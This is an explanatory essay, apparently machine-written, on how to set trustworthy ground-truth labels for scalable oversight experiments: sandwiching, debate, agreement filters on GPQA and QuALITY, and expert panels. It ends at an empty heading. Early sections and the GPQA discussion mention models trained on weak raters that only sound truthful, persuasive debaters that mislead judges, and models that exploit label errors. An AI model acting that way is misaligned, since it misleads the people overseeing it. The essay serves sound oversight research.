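# Establishing Ground Truth for Scalable Oversight Experiments When Experts Disagree

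## Why oversight experiments need an answer they can trust

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that asks how people can supervise AI systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task needs (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). The problem matters because developers train models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the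 answers that people call best (Irving and Askell, 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*).

Researchers have proposed several methods for helping the weaker supervisor, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production. The evidence for these methods therefore comes from theory and experiments, and an experiment has to establish whether the supervisor reached the right answer.

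Irving and Askell recognized early on that researchers want oversight methods for questions with no other source of truth, since they could otherwise train the model on that source directly. But nobody can measure whether a method worked on those questions. They therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Known answers come first on their list of nine requirements for a good experimental task, and plausible wrong answers come second. These two requirements are in tension, because the question must be easy enough for someone to have settled it and hard enough to fool the judge.

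A label is the answer that a dataset marks as correct, and it should match the ground truth, the answer that is actually correct. Experimenters see only the label. If it is wrong, they count a failure when a judge finds the ground truth, and a success when a persuasive model talks the judge into the wrong answer that matches the label. Irving and Askell worry most about these false successes, which could lead researchers to trust a method that does not work.

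### Sandwiching

Much of the experimental work follows a design from Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra's opening example was medical advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. GPT-3 was trained on a large amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed capable of giving a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But by default it continued whatever prompt it received, much as a random internet user might. The problem is how people who know less medicine than the model can get its best advice, and how they would know when they had it.

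Cotra proposed to "sandwich" the model between people who are worse than it at the task and people who are better, and to look for ways of helping the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. Bowman and colleagues apply this to the medical example, which they call purely illustrative. The non-experts have no clinical training. They understand the task and want good advice, but can neither give nor check it unaided. The model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, but also plenty of debunked research and uninformed posts, and it does not reliably offer the sound information. The experts are clinicians, who can judge the advice and will do so in good faith.

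The non-experts first work alone. They may prompt the model, train it or compare its answers for consistency, but they may not ask a clinician or consult a medical textbook. Once they believe they have succeeded, the clinicians compare the result with a model that they have carefully supervised themselves. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to do the final check on a future system that surpasses every expert. For the same reason, Cotra, replying to a reader, endorsed keeping experts and all their data out of the training process.

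*Confirmation bias* (2025) credits Irving and Askell with an earlier version of the idea, and researchers have used the same roles in new domains. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user with little software expertise who steers a model as it drafts product requirements.

Sandwiching needs people who are better than the model, and they have become harder to find. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, write that models now rival the best humans in domains where a program can verify the answer. In other domains, experts still outperform models. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six models on 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe; human experts solved over 90% of them and the best models about half. But these questions call for open-ended judgement, and human evaluators had to score the answers.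 If that pattern is general, sandwiching remains possible mainly where expert opinion is the only available standard, and disagreement between experts does the most damage there.

Cotra also considered what to do once no human is better than the model. Her suggestions included giving the experts AI assistance as well and using hindsight, as when a year of share prices shows which forecasts were right. For tasks that span several specialisms, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from the answers that experts rule out. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out one answer without knowing the right one. The estimate still depends on those exclusions being correct.

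### Debate, consultancy and direct answers

Sandwiching leaves open how the non-experts should use the model, and debate is one option. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, has two AI agents take turns making short statements before a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In later experiments, the agents usually argue for opposing answers to a question. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In an example from Irving and Askell, one agent proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange lets the judge weigh the passport problem even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

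The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited (polynomial) computing time can handle problems in the class NP by assessing answers directly, and problems in the broader class PSPACE by judging a perfectly played debate.

To find out whether the opposing debater helps, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy for this purpose. The judge hears a single adviser, assigned to defend the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces one expert who may be dishonest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that the even split probably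 makes consultancy easy to beat. They also ran open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues took the open form as their main baseline because it does not force the adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse.

In a simpler baseline, which Kenton and colleagues call direct question-answering, the judge answers the question alone. A method that does no better than this has not helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues score every condition by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label. In debates with assigned sides, the label also determines which debater the experimenters treat as honest.

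### From live experts to fixed labels

In the first test of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues used no experts. They took multiple-choice questions from existing datasets, let non-experts consult a model through chat, and scored their answers against the datasets' labels. They call this a relaxation of Cotra's design and acknowledge that, without experts, researchers cannot easily measure how well the model could have performed under expert supervision. They expected later work to bring experts back, and they list their reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as one of the result's limitations.

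Kenton and colleagues kept the fixed labels and also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models, which made an experiment of about five million model calls affordable. For datasets written by people, the labels are almost the only human judgement left in the experiment.

Using fixed labels instead of expert graders has another drawback. A clinician who grades advice at the end of an experiment can read the reasoning behind it, notice that the question omits the patient's age, consult a colleague, or concede that the non-experts have a point. A fixed label allows for none of this, so a non-expert who departs from it for a good reason is marked wrong. Bowman and colleagues met a mild form of this problem in their pilots with MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions for testing AI models. As far as they knew, they were the first to have human participants answer its questions.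 They found recurring formatting errors, and the dataset's maintainers corrected the most systematic ones.

### What a disagreement between experts can mean

Formatting errors are uncontroversial once someone spots them, but cases where two qualified people give different answers to the same question are harder.

When experts disagree, one of them may have made a careless mistake. For example, a radiologist might see a fracture but tick the box for the wrong wrist, which a second look would correct. In this case, the question has a ground truth and the evidence shows it.

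The evidence may also not settle the question. A scan can show a nodule without showing whether it is malignant. The nodule either is or isn't malignant, and a biopsy might reveal which, but two competent radiologists who have only the scan can reasonably disagree about which is more likely.

Experts may also disagree because the question has several defensible answers. Whether a frail 80-year-old should have an operation depends partly on how you weigh a longer life against months of recovery, so physicians who agree on every fact may still differ. Loose wording can also make more than one answer defensible, for example when "best treatment" could mean the most effective or the safest.

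Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw a similar division from a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with people who have worked on annotation teams. They call a slip "error" and an unsettled case "impossibility", and they divide questions with several defensible answers into ambiguity and subjectivity. They add the annotator's identity as a further source of disagreement. These problems can look alike in the finished data but need different fixes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by whether it stems from the data, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. That separation matters when deciding whether to hire more raters, because random slips tend to cancel out in a larger group and a shared misreading does not.

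If a label in an oversight experiment is wrong because of a slip, researchers need to correct it. If evidence is missing, they need to gather more, and until they do, the label may be right by luck but nobody can tell. If several answers are defensible, no correction will produce a single right label. A question is a faulty item if its label is wrong or if it has no single correct answer as written, because it can't be used to score a judge fairly.

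Sorting real disagreements into these kinds is hard. *VariErr NLI* (2024), which studies judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, states that the field lacks a theory and workable procedures for separating errors from legitimate variation. In its own procedure, annotators explain their labels and later check whether the explanations hold up. The proportions also depend on the material. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences, where over 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Slips probably make up a larger share on exam questions, where taste matters less.

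*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses a health benchmark in which physicians had separately tagged each prompt by the kind of uncertainty it involved. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases whose prompts lacked context or used unclear phrasing, compared with 13.4% of cases with medical ambiguity and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Better-written questions might therefore remove a good part of the disagreement. Agreement is also a poor sign that the evidence is conclusive, since physicians agreed about as often on medically open cases as on settled ones.

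### Measuring agreement with kappa

Percentages like these overstate how far experts see alike, because even people who guess will sometimes coincide. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts the part expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give its general form:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Two physicians who sorted scans into normal and abnormal by tossing fair coins would agree half the time. If two physicians who read the scans agree on 80% of them, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

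The result depends on how one defines chance. Cohen's kappa, a common version, is calculated as if each rater labeled cases at random but used each category as often as they actually did. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.69.

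When a finding is rare, kappa can be low even if raw agreement is high. Suppose two physicians each call 90% of scans normal and agree on 80% of them. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. This low value is fair because, with those proportions, the two physicians never agree that a particular scan is abnormal.

Even a kappa of 1 shows only that the raters agree. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can agree while misreading a concept in the same way. For example, two physicians who learned the same outdated rule could agree perfectly on wrong labels.

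### Four views on what to do

Researchers disagree about how to get reliable labels for experiments. Irving and Askell suggest choosing questions whose answers experts agree on. They call these answers "only approximate truth" but sufficient for informative experiments. Others would use adjudication, in which a panel settles each disagreement through discussion or a deciding expert. Some would instead record the disagreement as a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible answer. Still others would avoid questions of expert opinion and use tasks whose answers can be checked independently. Elasky and colleagues did this, choosing programming and logic problems after finding most available benchmarks "saturated or noisily labeled".

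These views differ first on whether a disputed question has one right answer. Requiring a panel to return a single verdict assumes that it does, while a soft label allows for several. They also differ on how useful disputed questions are to an experiment. Keeping only the questions experts agree on takes little expert time, but it may remove those on which supervisors most need help. A panel can keep the disputed questions, but it needs more expert time. Tasks that a program can check avoid the dispute, but they are poorly suited to Cotra's original purpose, which was to practise on "fuzzy" tasks such as health advice, for which no simple algorithm can supply an adequate training signal.

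## The view that agreement between experts is good enough

The easiest way to get usable labels is to use an agreement filter, which keeps a question only if independent experts give the answer marked correct. Researchers drop the questions that experts dispute, so nobody has to work out who was right. Some faulty questions pass the filter, but people who hold this view accept that as long as such questions are few and researchers know roughly how many there are.

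David Rein, who helped create GPQA, makes the fullest case for this view. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. After Twitter users found a mistake in one question and doubted the rest, Rein replied in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?* that GPQA almost certainly contained many more mistakes but was still a good test.

### How experts validated GPQA

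GPQA had experts in each field try to answer one another's questions as validators. Agreement between a validator and the question's writer is evidence that the question has a single correct answer. Validators agreed with the writer 65% of the time across the full set, so up to 35% of the questions might be faulty.

The true share of faulty questions should be lower than 35%, because the questions are very hard and two specialists in the same subfield can know different things. Rein and colleagues therefore read every validator's response. In a quarter of the cases where the validator disagreed with the question writer, the validator admitted or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 74%, and leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt.

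Most evaluations use a stricter selection of 198 questions, the "diamond" subset. A question qualifies if both validators gave the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Validators can reach the marked answer for the wrong reasons, so Rein puts the share of sound diamond questions somewhere between 74% and 100%. The share is 100% if validators never confirm an answer by mistake, and 74%, the same as in the pool the subset came from, if their confirmation means nothing. Rein guesses that false confirmations are rare, but nobody has measured them. The only way Rein can think of to do so is to have writers and validators discuss each question and see whether they understood it in the same way.

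The true share could be higher than 74%, because some validators who disagreed without admitting a mistake were probably wrong. It could also be lower, because others may have agreed with a wrong label. The admissions are also weaker evidence than independent answers, since a validator who has just learned the writer's answer may accept it too easily.

For example, the question that started the argument concerned Kraus operators, which describe how noise acts on a quantum system. The first validator answered it incorrectly, admitted "a careless mistake" and praised the question. The second pointed out that the wording was wrong, because it assigned the operators to a quantum state when they belong to a process. GPQA revised questions only once, after the first validation, so the wording stayed.

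More checking would have been expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary, with experts earning nearly $100 an hour. Rein roughly estimates that each question took 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two expert validations and 20 minutes for each of three attempts by non-experts, which adds up to two hours, or about $200. Experts are also hard to recruit, because the people who know most usually have good jobs and little need for extra income.

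### The ceiling argument

Rein argues that a dataset can be useful even without a strict filter. In the full set, up to 26% of the questions may be faulty. If a model's score on that set rises from 40% to 60%, the natural explanation is that the newer model knows more science. Above 74%, that explanation becomes less plausible, because the remaining questions may have no correct answer. Researchers can stop comparing models above 74% and still rely on the results below it.

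This assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the faulty labels. That is reasonable when a model answers questions alone, because nothing in particular pushes it toward a faulty label. It is less safe in an oversight experiment, where a persuasive debater may be arguing for that label.

Rein cautions that a model scoring well above the ceiling may be getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. A faulty question can still have a predictable "right" answer, for example if the writer relied on a common misconception or made an obvious typing error. The Kraus question also contained an error in a formula, yet a physicist told Rein that the answer marked correct could be recognised from conditions any valid answer must meet. Rein considers predicting such mistakes a useful skill, but it differs from answering hard science questions.

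Michael and colleagues had the same problem in their debates. They rewarded judges for choosing the answer marked correct, so when a question was ambiguous or wrong, the debate turned into an argument about what the question's writer had in mind.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The high score gives some support to Rein's guess that few diamond questions are faulty. If a model could only guess among the four options on faulty questions, its expected score could reach 96.3% only if at most about 5% of the questions were faulty. But a model that predicts the question writers' mistakes, or that saw the answers in training, could score as high on a much worse dataset, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether either has happened. *Auditing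 LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 diamond questions, typically ones where stronger models converge on an answer that isn't marked correct, but this could happen because the answer is a well-designed wrong option as well as because the label is wrong.

### The QuALITY-HARD filter

GPQA depends on scarce specialists. Several debate experiments have instead used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for which anyone with enough time to read can be the expert. It contains multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The question writers read the whole text first and earned bonuses for questions that were hard but had a clear answer.

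Two groups of readers then tested each question. Three or five untimed readers read the full text, chose an answer and said whether the question was answerable and unambiguous. Five hurried readers had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose. The label is the answer that won the majority vote, which differs from the writer's answer in about 4% of cases. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most untimed readers found unclear, and kept 88.4% of the 7,620 questions. The QuALITY-HARD subset is the roughly half of these that most hurried readers got wrong. The whole process cost $9.10 per question.

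For their debates, Michael and colleagues tightened the rule by requiring every untimed reader to have chosen the marked answer. They also removed questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also required that all untimed readers call the question unambiguous and that the writer's answer match the vote. The untimed readers show that the question has an answer, and the hurried readers show that someone without the full text is likely to miss it. Irving and Askell wanted both properties in a good experimental task.

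The test with hurried readers also selects for faulty questions. A hurried reader who finds the true answer to a mislabeled question is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. Suppose 2% of the questions that pass the untimed check are faulty. If hurried readers are marked wrong on all of these but on only half of the sound questions, about 4% of the "hard" questions are faulty.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a related effect for AFLite, a procedure that uses a model to filter out easy examples. As the filtering model got stronger, human annotators disagreed on a larger share of the selected examples. The two halves of QuALITY differ in a similar way. When Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new untimed readers, the majority answer matched the label on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Some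 of the mismatches must be misreadings by the new readers, but others could be due to faulty questions.

Requiring three to five careful readers to agree on an answer did not remove all the doubtful labels. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had access to the whole story, to rate the answer marked correct. The debaters rated it completely arguable 10% of the time and probably or certainly wrong another 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%. The ratings may be somewhat harsh, since half of the debaters had just argued against the marked answer.

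### How much error a filter lets through

A simple model shows how unanimous agreement can leave so many doubtful labels. Let ε be the label error rate before filtering, r the chance that a validator confirms a right label, and w the chance that a validator confirms a wrong one. If two validators work independently and both must confirm the label, the error rate among the questions that survive is

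ε′ = εw² / (εw² + (1 − ε)r²)

Suppose 90% of 1,000 labels are right and each validator confirms a right label 65% of the time, as in GPQA's full set. About 380 of the 900 correctly labeled questions pass. If each validator confirms a wrong label only 10% of the time, just one of the 100 mislabeled questions passes, so about 0.3% of the remaining questions are mislabeled. This is the situation Rein hopes for. If each validator confirms a wrong label 50% of the time, 25 mislabeled questions pass, and about 6% of the remaining questions are mislabeled.

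A shared misconception can easily produce a rate of 50%, even among experts. Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg), and a question writer who believed it could readily find validators who agreed. The rate can also reach 50% without a misconception. If two options are equally defensible, each validator will choose the marked one about half the time, and about a quarter of such questions will pass.

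The formula also assumes that the validators make mistakes independently, which is false if they share a misconception. The table compares independent validators with the extreme case, in which both always confirm the same wrong labels.

| Chance that a validator confirms a wrong label | Do both confirm the same wrong labels? | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Faulty share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
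| 10% | No, they err independently | 381 | 0.3% |
| 10% | Yes, always | 390 | 2.6% |
| 50% | No, they err independently | 405 | 6.2% |
| 50% | Yes, always | 430 | 11.6% |

In the last row, filtering raises the share of wrong labels above the initial 10%. The validators' unrelated errors removed more than half of the sound questions, while their shared errors let half of the faulty ones through. Adding a third validator of the same kind would raise the faulty share to about 17%. When errors are independent, a third validator helps only slightly. In the 50% case, the faulty share falls from 6.2% to 4.8%, and only 26% of the questions remain. Validators with different training would probably help more than extra validators with the same training.

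Using AI models as validators does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions by inspecting every one that at least one of several models got wrong. They note that their count is a lower bound, because all the models might read an ambiguous question the same way its writer did.

### What a filter throws away

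In the example where 381 questions are kept, the filter discards 619, of which 520 had the right label. At GPQA's rough cost of $200 a question, each question kept would cost more than $500. Filtering removes a smaller share of exam questions. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of language models in Urdu, kept 82.3% of 17,565 exam questions under a rule that two annotators had to agree. Disagreement caused about half of the exclusions, and most of the others were questions that annotators had flagged, mainly for garbled scans or malformed options.

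The questions that pass validation also tend to be easier than the ones that fail. Suppose experts get half of the sound questions right 90% of the time and the other half only 40% of the time, which again averages 65%. Two independent validators will both confirm 81% of the easier questions but only 16% of the harder ones. Harder questions therefore fall from half of the sound questions to about a sixth of those that remain.

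An oversight method could therefore do well on the questions experts agreed on and fail on those that divided them. Research on software that detects offensive language provides some evidence of this. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that a classifier's performance dropped sharply on test items where annotators agreed less, and warned that a system can score well simply because its test lacks difficult examples.

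Defenders of filtering can reply that a clean, easy test is more useful than a hard one with bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues give good evidence for this. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and many researchers blamed bad labels for the remaining failures. Vendrow and colleagues did find errors in about 5% of the problems. But after they corrected or removed the faulty items they found in fifteen older benchmarks, models still made real mistakes on most of them. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models tested in early 2025 answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one over 85% of the time. On the original benchmarks, such failures were hard to distinguish from label errors.

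The same reasoning applies to judges in an oversight experiment. When a judge gets a clean question wrong, the researchers know that the oversight method failed. A question that is easy for experts can still be hard for the judge. A QuALITY question may be simple for a reader who has the whole story, but a judge who has not seen the story can do little better than guess. On GPQA, according to Artificial Analysis, skilled non-experts scored only 34% even with web access. An oversight experiment needs a gap between the judge and the expert, and that gap can be large even on questions that experts agree about, which is probably the best argument for filtering.

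Even on this view, a dataset with high expert agreement can be a bad one. Rein wants expert agreement to be as high as possible but cares more about whether a test measures the right thing. Cheaper methods, such as scraping questions from the internet or generating them with models, often produce high agreement but make the test worse at measuring the right thing.

The kind of knowledge gap between judge and expert also matters. In QuALITY, the judge can't read the text, but a debater can partly make up for this by quoting the right paragraph. A patient judging medical advice lacks years of training, which quotations can't supply. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for larger gaps in knowledge or for differences in reasoning skill, and that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions. Experts often disagree about such questions, so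 filtering for agreement would remove many of the cases needed to test this.

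## The view that disagreement should be settled by a panel

An agreement filter discards the questions that experts dispute. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, strongly advise medical researchers against the equivalent practice of excluding patients whose diagnosis experts dispute. Excluding these hard cases makes a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is. The usual alternative in medicine is to have several experts produce one verdict for every patient. That verdict becomes the reference standard, the best available answer against which researchers score a test, and serves the same purpose as the label in an oversight experiment.

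People who favour panels think most disagreement comes from slips, which experts would correct once a colleague pointed them out. If so, discarding disputed questions wastes good questions, and recording the dispute as a soft label preserves those slips.

### How a panel reaches one verdict

Suppose three radiologists examine a chest X-ray and only one of them reports a broken rib.

Under a majority vote, each radiologist reads the image alone and the label is "no fracture", but nobody finds out why the third radiologist disagreed. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* used a vote among five emergency physicians, who interpreted recordings of the heart's electrical activity. An answer became the label if at least three physicians gave it. Otherwise, a cardiologist decided.

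In discussion to consensus, the radiologists look at the image together and talk until they agree. Some panels discuss every case. In others, members first answer independently and then discuss only the cases they disagree on, which saves time and records what each person thought before hearing the others.

With a tie-breaker, two experts read an image independently, and a third decides the answer if they disagree. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, at least two members of a seven-person panel read each heart ultrasound, and a third reader settled discrepancies.

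In anonymous structured rounds, the radiologists answer independently, then read one another's answers and comments without names attached, and answer again. They stop when they agree or reach a set number of rounds, and a vote can settle any remaining disagreement.

Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed 318 diagnostic studies published between June 2012 and October 2022. In 33% of them, researchers combined independent answers by a rule such as majority vote, or dropped cases where the answers were not unanimous. Panels discussed every case in 27%, discussed only disputed cases in 11% and used a tie-breaker in 8%. The procedure was unclear in the remaining 21%.

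### What voting alone achieves

Voting improves accuracy because independent mistakes tend to be outvoted. If each of three readers is right with probability p, and there are two possible answers, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three readers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such readers, the majority is right in 94.2%.

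Shared errors reduce the gain from using a panel. Suppose every reader gets the same 10% of X-rays wrong, perhaps because the heart hides the fracture. Readers who are 80% accurate overall must be right on 88.9% of the other images. A majority of three is then right on 86.9% of all images, and a majority of five on 89.0%. Accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many readers the researchers add.

*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) reports a simulation of this problem. Simulated experts estimated each patient's probability of disease from the same four imperfect tests, and their combined verdict served as the reference standard for a new test. The new test's estimated sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) had the same average error with two, three or ten experts. In one scenario with ten experts, a test that detected 75% of sick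 patients appeared to detect only 59%. Giving the experts more accurate tests reduced the error. For an oversight experiment, this suggests spending money on better evidence for labelers before spending it on more labelers.

### What discussion adds to a vote

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much more a panel can find by discussing cases after it has voted. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every image on which they had differed, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until they agreed.

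In the final verdicts, 210 of the 1,813 gradable images showed moderate disease or worse. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these. Their majority vote caught 185, or 88.1%. The other 25 were found only in discussion, and in 22 of them the majority had seen no disease. Kappa would not have revealed these misses. Agreement between the vote and the final verdict was 0.91 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more heavily than small ones, because most of the images were healthy and easy to grade.

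The formula predicts that a majority vote would catch about 86.7% of cases if the specialists missed them independently, and the actual vote did slightly better. The specialists may still have shared errors. They discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so any lesion that all three missed kept its wrong label and was not counted. A panel can look for such cases by rechecking some of the undisputed answers. In the study of heart recordings, the cardiologist did something similar by reviewing a random sample of those that most readers had called negative.

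The specialists' disagreements with other doctors give some support to the view that most disagreement is error. Three ophthalmologists graded the same images, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' final verdict on 193 images. A retina specialist assigned a likely reason to each difference. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, explained 36%. Artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease, explained another 20%. A second look can correct both kinds of mistake. However, this classification treats the panel's verdict as correct, so it can't show how often the ophthalmologists were right.

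Other disputes ended because the specialists agreed on new definitions. The standard scale did not make clear, for example, whether an image with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many of the disagreements disappeared once the three specialists set more precise boundaries, but another panel could reasonably have drawn them elsewhere. In an oversight experiment, a judge who doesn't know the panel's definitions could reason well and still be marked wrong. Researchers can prevent this by including the definitions in the question.

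Better labels also changed what Krause and colleagues concluded about their AI system. They tested whether sharper images helped it detect mild or worse disease, measured by AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sharper images raised the score by only about 1% against the voted labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the panel's final verdicts. The likely explanation is that a microaneurysm fills one pixel or less in the low-resolution images and about seven in the sharper ones, so the system learned to detect lesions that the vote missed, and scoring against the voted labels didn't count these as correct. For moderate or worse disease, sharper images helped more against the voted labels (a gain of 0.026) than against the final verdicts (0.018). Researchers therefore can't assume they know whether poor labels will understate or overstate an improvement.

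### Disagreements that survive discussion

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examines how experts settle disputes about the stages of sleep in medical recordings. The study involved 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases, according to the University of Waterloo. Adjudication led to significant revisions in measurements that matter for treatment, but some disagreements persisted after the experts had discussed them. The factors that predicted whether experts would disagree also affected whether they could resolve the disagreement, though not in the same way. If a panel reports only its final labels, readers can't tell which ones the experts came to agree on and which were assigned despite continuing disagreement.

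The written discussion can be useful in itself. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment with ten eye-care professionals who were not specialists. Some learned only which difficult cases they had mislabeled, while others also read the experts' discussions of those cases. The second group understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better. In an oversight experiment, researchers could use the discussion to check a label when a judge gives a good argument against it.

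### Whether another panel would agree

A panel can agree unanimously on a verdict that a different panel would reject. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,100 chest X-rays and two separate panels. Three radiologists from each panel independently checked every image for six findings. Each panel then discussed its own disagreements in rounds. The radiologists took turns in random order and could read the earlier answers and comments, which were shown without names.

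The panels resolved 88% of disagreements within two rounds. Duggan and colleagues then compared the panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can be used when the group of readers changes. An alpha of 0 means the answers are unreliable, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Two individual readers | Two panels, by majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
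| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lung (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Panels agreed with each other more than individuals did on every finding, which is good evidence for using more than one expert. Discussion further improved agreement by a large amount for fractures and fluid, but by little or nothing for the other four findings. On one X-ray, some members of both panels noticed a possible pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. After discussion, the two panels reached opposite conclusions about whether it was there.

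The kind of disagreement explains much of the pattern. When radiologists disagreed about a fracture, it was usually because someone had overlooked it, and they accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. For fluid in the lung, they could all see the same faint markings but differed on how many it takes to call the lung abnormal. A panel can agree on a threshold through discussion, but another panel may choose a different one. After their discussions, one panel reported 25 to 66 more positive cases than the other for every finding except fractures. For nodules, part of the gap arose because this panel more often chose a "hedge" option, which Duggan and colleagues counted as positive.

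Defenders of panels can reply that this is a reason to improve the procedure. Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds beforehand for findings such as fluid and an enlarged heart. For fractures, they suggest skipping discussion and accepting the finding if any of three readers reports it, a rule that gave an alpha of 0.75 between panels. For nodules, they concede that researchers may need another type of scan, since discussion can't reveal what an X-ray doesn't show.

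Few researchers check whether their panel's verdicts are reproducible. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 46% used two experts and 29% used three. Only 17 of the 81 studies gave a kappa or a percentage for agreement. Ten of those measured agreement between individual members, and the other seven, or 9% of all the studies, tested whether the group's decision was reproducible. In the later review by Kellerhuis and colleagues, panels of three were the most common, and 5% of studies recorded how certain the experts were.

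Some panels keep only the final verdict, so readers cannot tell whether the members agreed at once or only after a long argument. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed each of 110 images until they were unanimous, and the researchers kept no individual ratings.

As an easy test, Bertens and colleagues suggest giving the panel a sample of its old cases again without showing the first verdicts. This would reveal careless or arbitrary decisions, but not the problem that Duggan and colleagues found, because a panel with an unusually low threshold could repeat all its verdicts. A separate panel is a better check, even if it sees only a sample of the questions.

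### Two panels at work in 2026

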